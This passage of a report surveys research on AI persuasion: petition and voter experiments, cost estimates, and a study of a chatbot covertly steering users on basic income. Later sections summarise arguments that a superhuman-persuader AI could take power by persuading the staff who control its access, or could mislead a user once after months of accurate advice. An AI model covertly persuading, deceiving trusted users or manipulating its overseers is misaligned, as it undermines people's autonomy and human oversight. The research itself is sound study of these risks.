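| Makes many claims, some of them false by accident | No | Probably not, if the provider has warned of errors |
| Selects true facts and hides the rest | No | Unclear |
| Openly fits an accurate argument to the listener | No | No |

The rules are strictest about pressure and deliberate lies. They mostly don't cover the method that worked best in the large experiments, supplying many facts with little checking. The Commission's guidelines exempt misleading output that results from hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, as long as the provider has told users it can happen. A chatbot that runs out of accurate facts and continues with false ones fits this exemption well. A campaign that told a model to use as many facts as possible, knowing that this lowers the model's accuracy, would have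 a weaker claim to the exemption, because the guidelines call for companies to take steps against foreseeable harm.

DeepMind's threshold comes closest to covering persuasion by a flood of claims. Akbulut and colleagues' measure of efficacy counts every changed belief, so a model that persuaded people this way would score highly. But the threshold concerns manipulative capabilities, so the company would still have to decide whether the flood was manipulation or just a well-informed argument, and the list of tactics would not help.

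OpenAI's monitoring could detect a coordinated campaign regardless of how the campaign persuades people, for instance by flagging many accounts that push the same message. It would probably miss a single conversation in which a model persuades someone of a false belief while answering their question. Neither company can monitor an open model on someone else's computer, and the 77,000-person study showed that even a small model can be very persuasive.

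Developers could build a better test from existing methods. They could count false claims as well as emotional tactics, then repeat the experiment with the model limited to true statements, as Costello and colleagues did with conspiracy theories. A large drop in the model's influence would show that much of it had depended on being free to mislead, even if the transcripts contained no threats, guilt or flattery. Developers could also check for selective use of true facts by showing participants the strongest opposing evidence afterwards and measuring how much of the change in their views remained.

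## From changed opinions to petitions and votes

Whether a persuasive chatbot can affect politics depends on what people do after talking to it, but most experiments measure only their opinions. The contests with professional canvassers also measured small donations. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would sign a petition for a political cause.

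### Signing a real petition

The researchers ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, one in September 2025 and one in March 2026. They randomly assigned each participant to one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament, proportional representation or the treatment of mother pigs. About four-fifths then talked with an AI model instructed to get them to sign a petition without revealing this aim. These conversations lasted seven minutes on average. The control group chatted about a neutral topic, such as recycling. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a real petition and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only completed signatures.

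The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the first experiment, they also raised the average donation to the organisation by 8 pence. Participants could earn the organisation more money by clicking a button up to 100 times, and those who had talked to the AI about the cause clicked about two more times than the others. This difference depended partly on a single petition about child poverty.

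The second experiment used newer models, different instructions and two new petitions, so it is unclear why its effect was larger. The new instructions can't be the whole reason, because an instruction used in both experiments added about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second.

Neither experiment included human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other petition experiments and found that their own effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of methods such as face-to-face canvassing. But the earlier experiments varied a lot, so this comparison can't show that AI would outperform a human canvasser. Signing also took little effort and came straight after the conversation, in a survey that people were being paid to finish.

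### Changing minds and getting people to act

In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies, each with about 1,000 people. Giving new facts about the issue, which had worked best for changing opinions in the 77,000-person study, increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points. Leading them from a shared value through small commitments to a pledge added 20.6 points. The most successful instruction, at 23.7 points, described all the other strategies and let the model choose among them.

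Facts are therefore not the best way to get people to act, though an increase of 16 points is still large. In the first experiment, the instruction to give facts was about as effective at getting signatures as a random selection from 200 other prompts, but it had almost three times their effect on support for the petition.

The researchers also found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed opinions most won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few points to compare, the 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong link remains possible. The versions from which people said they had learned most also tended to change opinions most, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, but they did not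 win more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16).

A likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signatures rose mainly among those who already did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. For example, a resident who already wants the high street closed to cars gains little from another fact about exhaust fumes, but may act on a reminder that the council's consultation ends on Friday.

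Mobilisation can be innocent, since a plan helps people do what they already want. The series of commitments is harder to judge. Like the arguments Locke described, it uses people's own concessions to put pressure on them. But it relies on their wish to appear consistent, which is no reason to think the petition is right.

### Candidates and ballot measures

Changing someone's vote is harder than getting a sympathiser to sign a petition. Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election (described in Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The model had instructions to be respectful, stick to facts and fit its arguments to the participant's stated political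 preferences.

The conversations increased support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. The effect was larger when people had opposed the candidate and when the model discussed policies instead of personality. According to Science News, conversations also moved voters in the other two countries towards the candidate they liked less.

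The effect was much larger for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points. Most people have heard far fewer arguments about psychedelics than about Donald Trump, so the chatbot had more new arguments to offer. Party loyalty probably mattered less too.

Vargiu and Nai note that the effect in the presidential race was larger than the average effect of political advertising, which they estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. However, the effect in the presidential race was measured as movement on a scale from Trump to Harris, not as changes in vote choice. Someone who moves from 20 to 23 on that scale will still vote for Trump.

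Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with videos directly in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* and found no advantage for the chatbots. In the first of two experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to some participants that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, while others watched a teacher make the same case in a three-minute video. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained after five weeks. In the second, which covered three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

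These chatbots could probably have been much more persuasive. Their instructions emphasised listening and building rapport, which did poorly in the 77,000-person study. They typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, while the AI that beat the debaters wrote about that many in a single reply. In 2026, newer models raised support for the same tuition policy by about 20 points.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

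People in all these experiments were paid to take part. A campaign has to find its own listeners, so Chen and colleagues tried three ways of recruiting them. They assumed each conversation would have the same lasting effect as in their first experiment, 5 percentage points, and divided the cost of a conversation by 0.05.

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
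|---|---|---|
| Advert on Meta's platforms, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advert on Meta's platforms, $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

For comparison, they estimated that persuading a voter with YouTube adverts costs $100. This assumes that adverts keep only 1% of the effect they have in a paid experiment, because people pay less attention on YouTube. That was the lowest answer from the 12 experts the researchers asked, whose median answer was 14%. The researchers did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. Other writers have repeated the cost estimates as evidence that AI persuasion is cheaper, but the comparison depends heavily on the 1% assumption.

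At 5 cents per viewing, an advert with 1% of the experimental effect changes the minds of 0.05% of viewers and costs $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100 per voter persuaded. With the median answer, it changes the minds of 0.7% and costs about $7 per voter persuaded, roughly a tenth of the chatbot's cost. More persuasive models would narrow this gap. If a conversation had an immediate effect of 20 points that faded by the same proportion, the chatbot's cost would fall to between about $31 and $48.

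### From one conversation to an electorate

Few people respond to an invitation to talk. The paid advert on Meta's platforms reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them, or 0.88%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The number of people a campaign persuades can be estimated by multiplying four quantities:

people reached × share who talk × effect of a conversation × share of the effect that lasts.

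Suppose a million people see the advert. About 8,800 have a conversation, the immediate effect is 13 percentage points, and 38% of it remains five weeks later:

1,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.13 × 0.38 ≈ 435.

The campaign gains one supporter for every 2,300 people who see the advert. This figure is probably too optimistic, because people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the paid participants on whom the 13-point estimate is based.

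A better persuader would not change this result much. Even if it permanently converted everyone it talked to, it could gain at most 8,800 supporters. If the whole million talked to today's chatbot instead, the campaign would gain about 49,000. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint by their co-author Ben Tappin that makes this point in its title, *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness*.

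Petitions avoid one of these losses because a signature still counts after the signer has lost interest, so the last factor is 1. If the 8,800 people responded as those in the second petition experiment did, the campaign would gain about 1,700 signatures. A chatbot that talks to people just before they vote likewise needs only a brief effect.

### When the chatbot raises the subject itself

The company behind a popular chatbot doesn't need to advertise to reach an audience, but its users rarely discuss elections. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together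 made up 5.75%. The people who raise politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

The researchers tested what a company could achieve by secretly instructing its chatbot to bring up a political subject. They built their own assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the assistant argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs.

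This changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support. A single open conversation about basic income at the end changed other participants' opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

One reason for the gap is that the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. The researchers had chosen basic income because it relates to many everyday topics, and they added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. A company trying to influence opinion on abortion would have fewer openings, since only 0.04% of conversations on the platform were about abortion.

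The remarks also had little effect on the people who received them, changing their opinions by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. Sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open discussion, so the remarks had little room for the many facts that make chatbots persuasive.

Participants with the persuasive assistant were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that tried harder to persuade users would risk losing them. However, the researchers chose a restrained instruction and did not train the model to persuade. They also point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

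### Could AI become a superhuman persuader?

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, thinks current systems persuade within the human range. He places them between professionals and the very best humans in laboratory conversations, and between ordinary people and professionals in the wider world. In an earlier article, he gave more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the limited experimental evidence. As part of his reasoning, he now adds that industries built on persuasion have adopted language models at about the usual rate for office work, whereas software companies, where AI matches professionals at many tasks, have adopted them much faster.

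But he expects AI to become meaningfully better than the best humans at several kinds of persuasion, perhaps soon. He has in mind an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not hypnosis or irresistible arguments. He argues that this ability would matter in many of the most likely ways AI systems could take power from people. Even without a takeover, it could spread false beliefs when society most needs good judgement, or lock in people's preferences before they have thought them through. He now thinks AI is somewhat more likely to automate AI research before it becomes this persuasive.

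Felix Simon doubts that persuasive AI will matter as much as some people claim, because he thinks getting attention is the hard part and established views are hard to shift. David Rand, a researcher on the voter experiments, also says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that it is hard to get people to engage with a chatbot at all.

The calculation above supports Simon and Tappin's doubts about mass persuasion through volume, which needs millions of people willing to read. It is less clear that their objection applies to a takeover. An AI seeking power might need to persuade only a few people, such as the staff who decide what it may access, who may already work with it all day.

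Part of the disagreement is about what persuasion includes. Linch counts the ability to capture attention and build relationships, so for him a system that nobody wants to listen to isn't yet very persuasive. Simon treats attention as a separate problem.

Linch's argument depends mainly on tailoring messages to the listener and building trust over time, which have less evidence behind them than volume does. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from customised messages, and in the persuasion game o3 did badly when it had to draw information out of a listener who volunteered none. Both are weak tests of what an AI could learn about a colleague over a year.

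Evidence on trust is also thin. In the eight-week experiment, the secret remarks had a larger effect on participants who trusted the assistant than on those who did not (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The effect did not clearly grow over time. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) reports that people who talked repeatedly to AI designed to seek a relationship came to want more of its company while enjoying it less. This shows that people can become attached to an AI, but not that they will do what it suggests.

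Linch also includes changing what people think others will do, for example by convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup. The 77,000-person study provides little evidence about this danger. It found that citing other people's opinions worked no better than a basic instruction to persuade, but a general has much stronger reasons to care what the other generals will do than a voter has to care what strangers think about a policy.

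### Is there a limit to how persuadable people are?

Some people doubt that much stronger persuasion is possible. McKenna makes this case in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, using Mercier and Sperber's work on wary listeners. If that wariness evolved, better technology may not overcome it. Propaganda and marketing usually have small effects, despite the money and talent that go into them.

This argument is strongest against an AI that relies only on saying more, which would soon reach a limit. The AI that beat the debaters wrote about 1,900 words in 14 minutes, or 136 words a minute. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so someone who read the whole time could take in less than twice as much. Later claims also seem to add less than earlier ones.

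Wariness may offer less protection against a trusted assistant. People judge a source partly by its record, and an AI could give accurate advice for months before misleading someone once. It could also mislead its user only about things the user can't check. In the contests with debaters, listeners barely noticed inaccurate claims even when they came from a stranger.

The contests support both sides. AI beat the debaters, so the best human result was not the limit of persuasion. But AI lost its lead when it had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did, and a superhuman persuader in Linch's sense would have to keep its lead under that restriction.

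### Who controls the supply of arguments

McKenna worries about AI persuasion even if it never surpasses human persuasion and uses only genuine reasons. People can't think of every argument themselves, so they depend on others for many of them, through conversation, the media, universities and think tanks. McKenna calls this the marketplace of arguments and hopes that it will offer a fair sample from each side. AI can produce huge numbers of arguments, but only a few companies have the resources to build the leading systems. Those companies could decide which arguments most people hear, and they might distort the balance even with good intentions.

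This concern depends on control of supply and on volume, meaning the number of messages across a whole society rather than the number of claims in one conversation. University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* makes the related point that even modestly persuasive messages, in large enough numbers, can make coordinated campaigns harder to identify.

Control of supply matters most for the assistants that people already consult, because it is much harder to compete for that position than to produce persuasive text. Arguments are becoming easier for everyone to produce, and even a small open model can be very persuasive, so a campaign doesn't need a leading company's permission to generate them.

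The eight-week experiment is the closest test of this kind of control, and its small effect is reassuring. But the assistant added its remarks to conversations about other subjects, where users could notice them. A company could instead slant the answers people get when they ask about a policy. If the assistant gives three strong arguments for basic income and two weak ones against it, users are unlikely to notice anything unusual. The experiment did not test this kind of selection, or its effect across many subjects over many years.

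Supply can also become uneven without anyone intending it. Vargiu and Nai report that in the voter experiments, models were told to be truthful, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates still made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones in every country. The cause is uncertain. The models may have learned from text with fewer accurate arguments for one side, or the candidates' own claims may have differed in accuracy.

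The researchers who ran the eight-week experiment suggest that outsiders could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for changes in its answers. Auditors would have more chances to catch a company that steered people on many issues. Repeated questioning would reveal a sudden change more easily than a bias present from the start. To find that kind of bias, auditors would need to decide what a fair balance of arguments is, and McKenna expects people to disagree about that for the same political reasons that they disagree about the issues.
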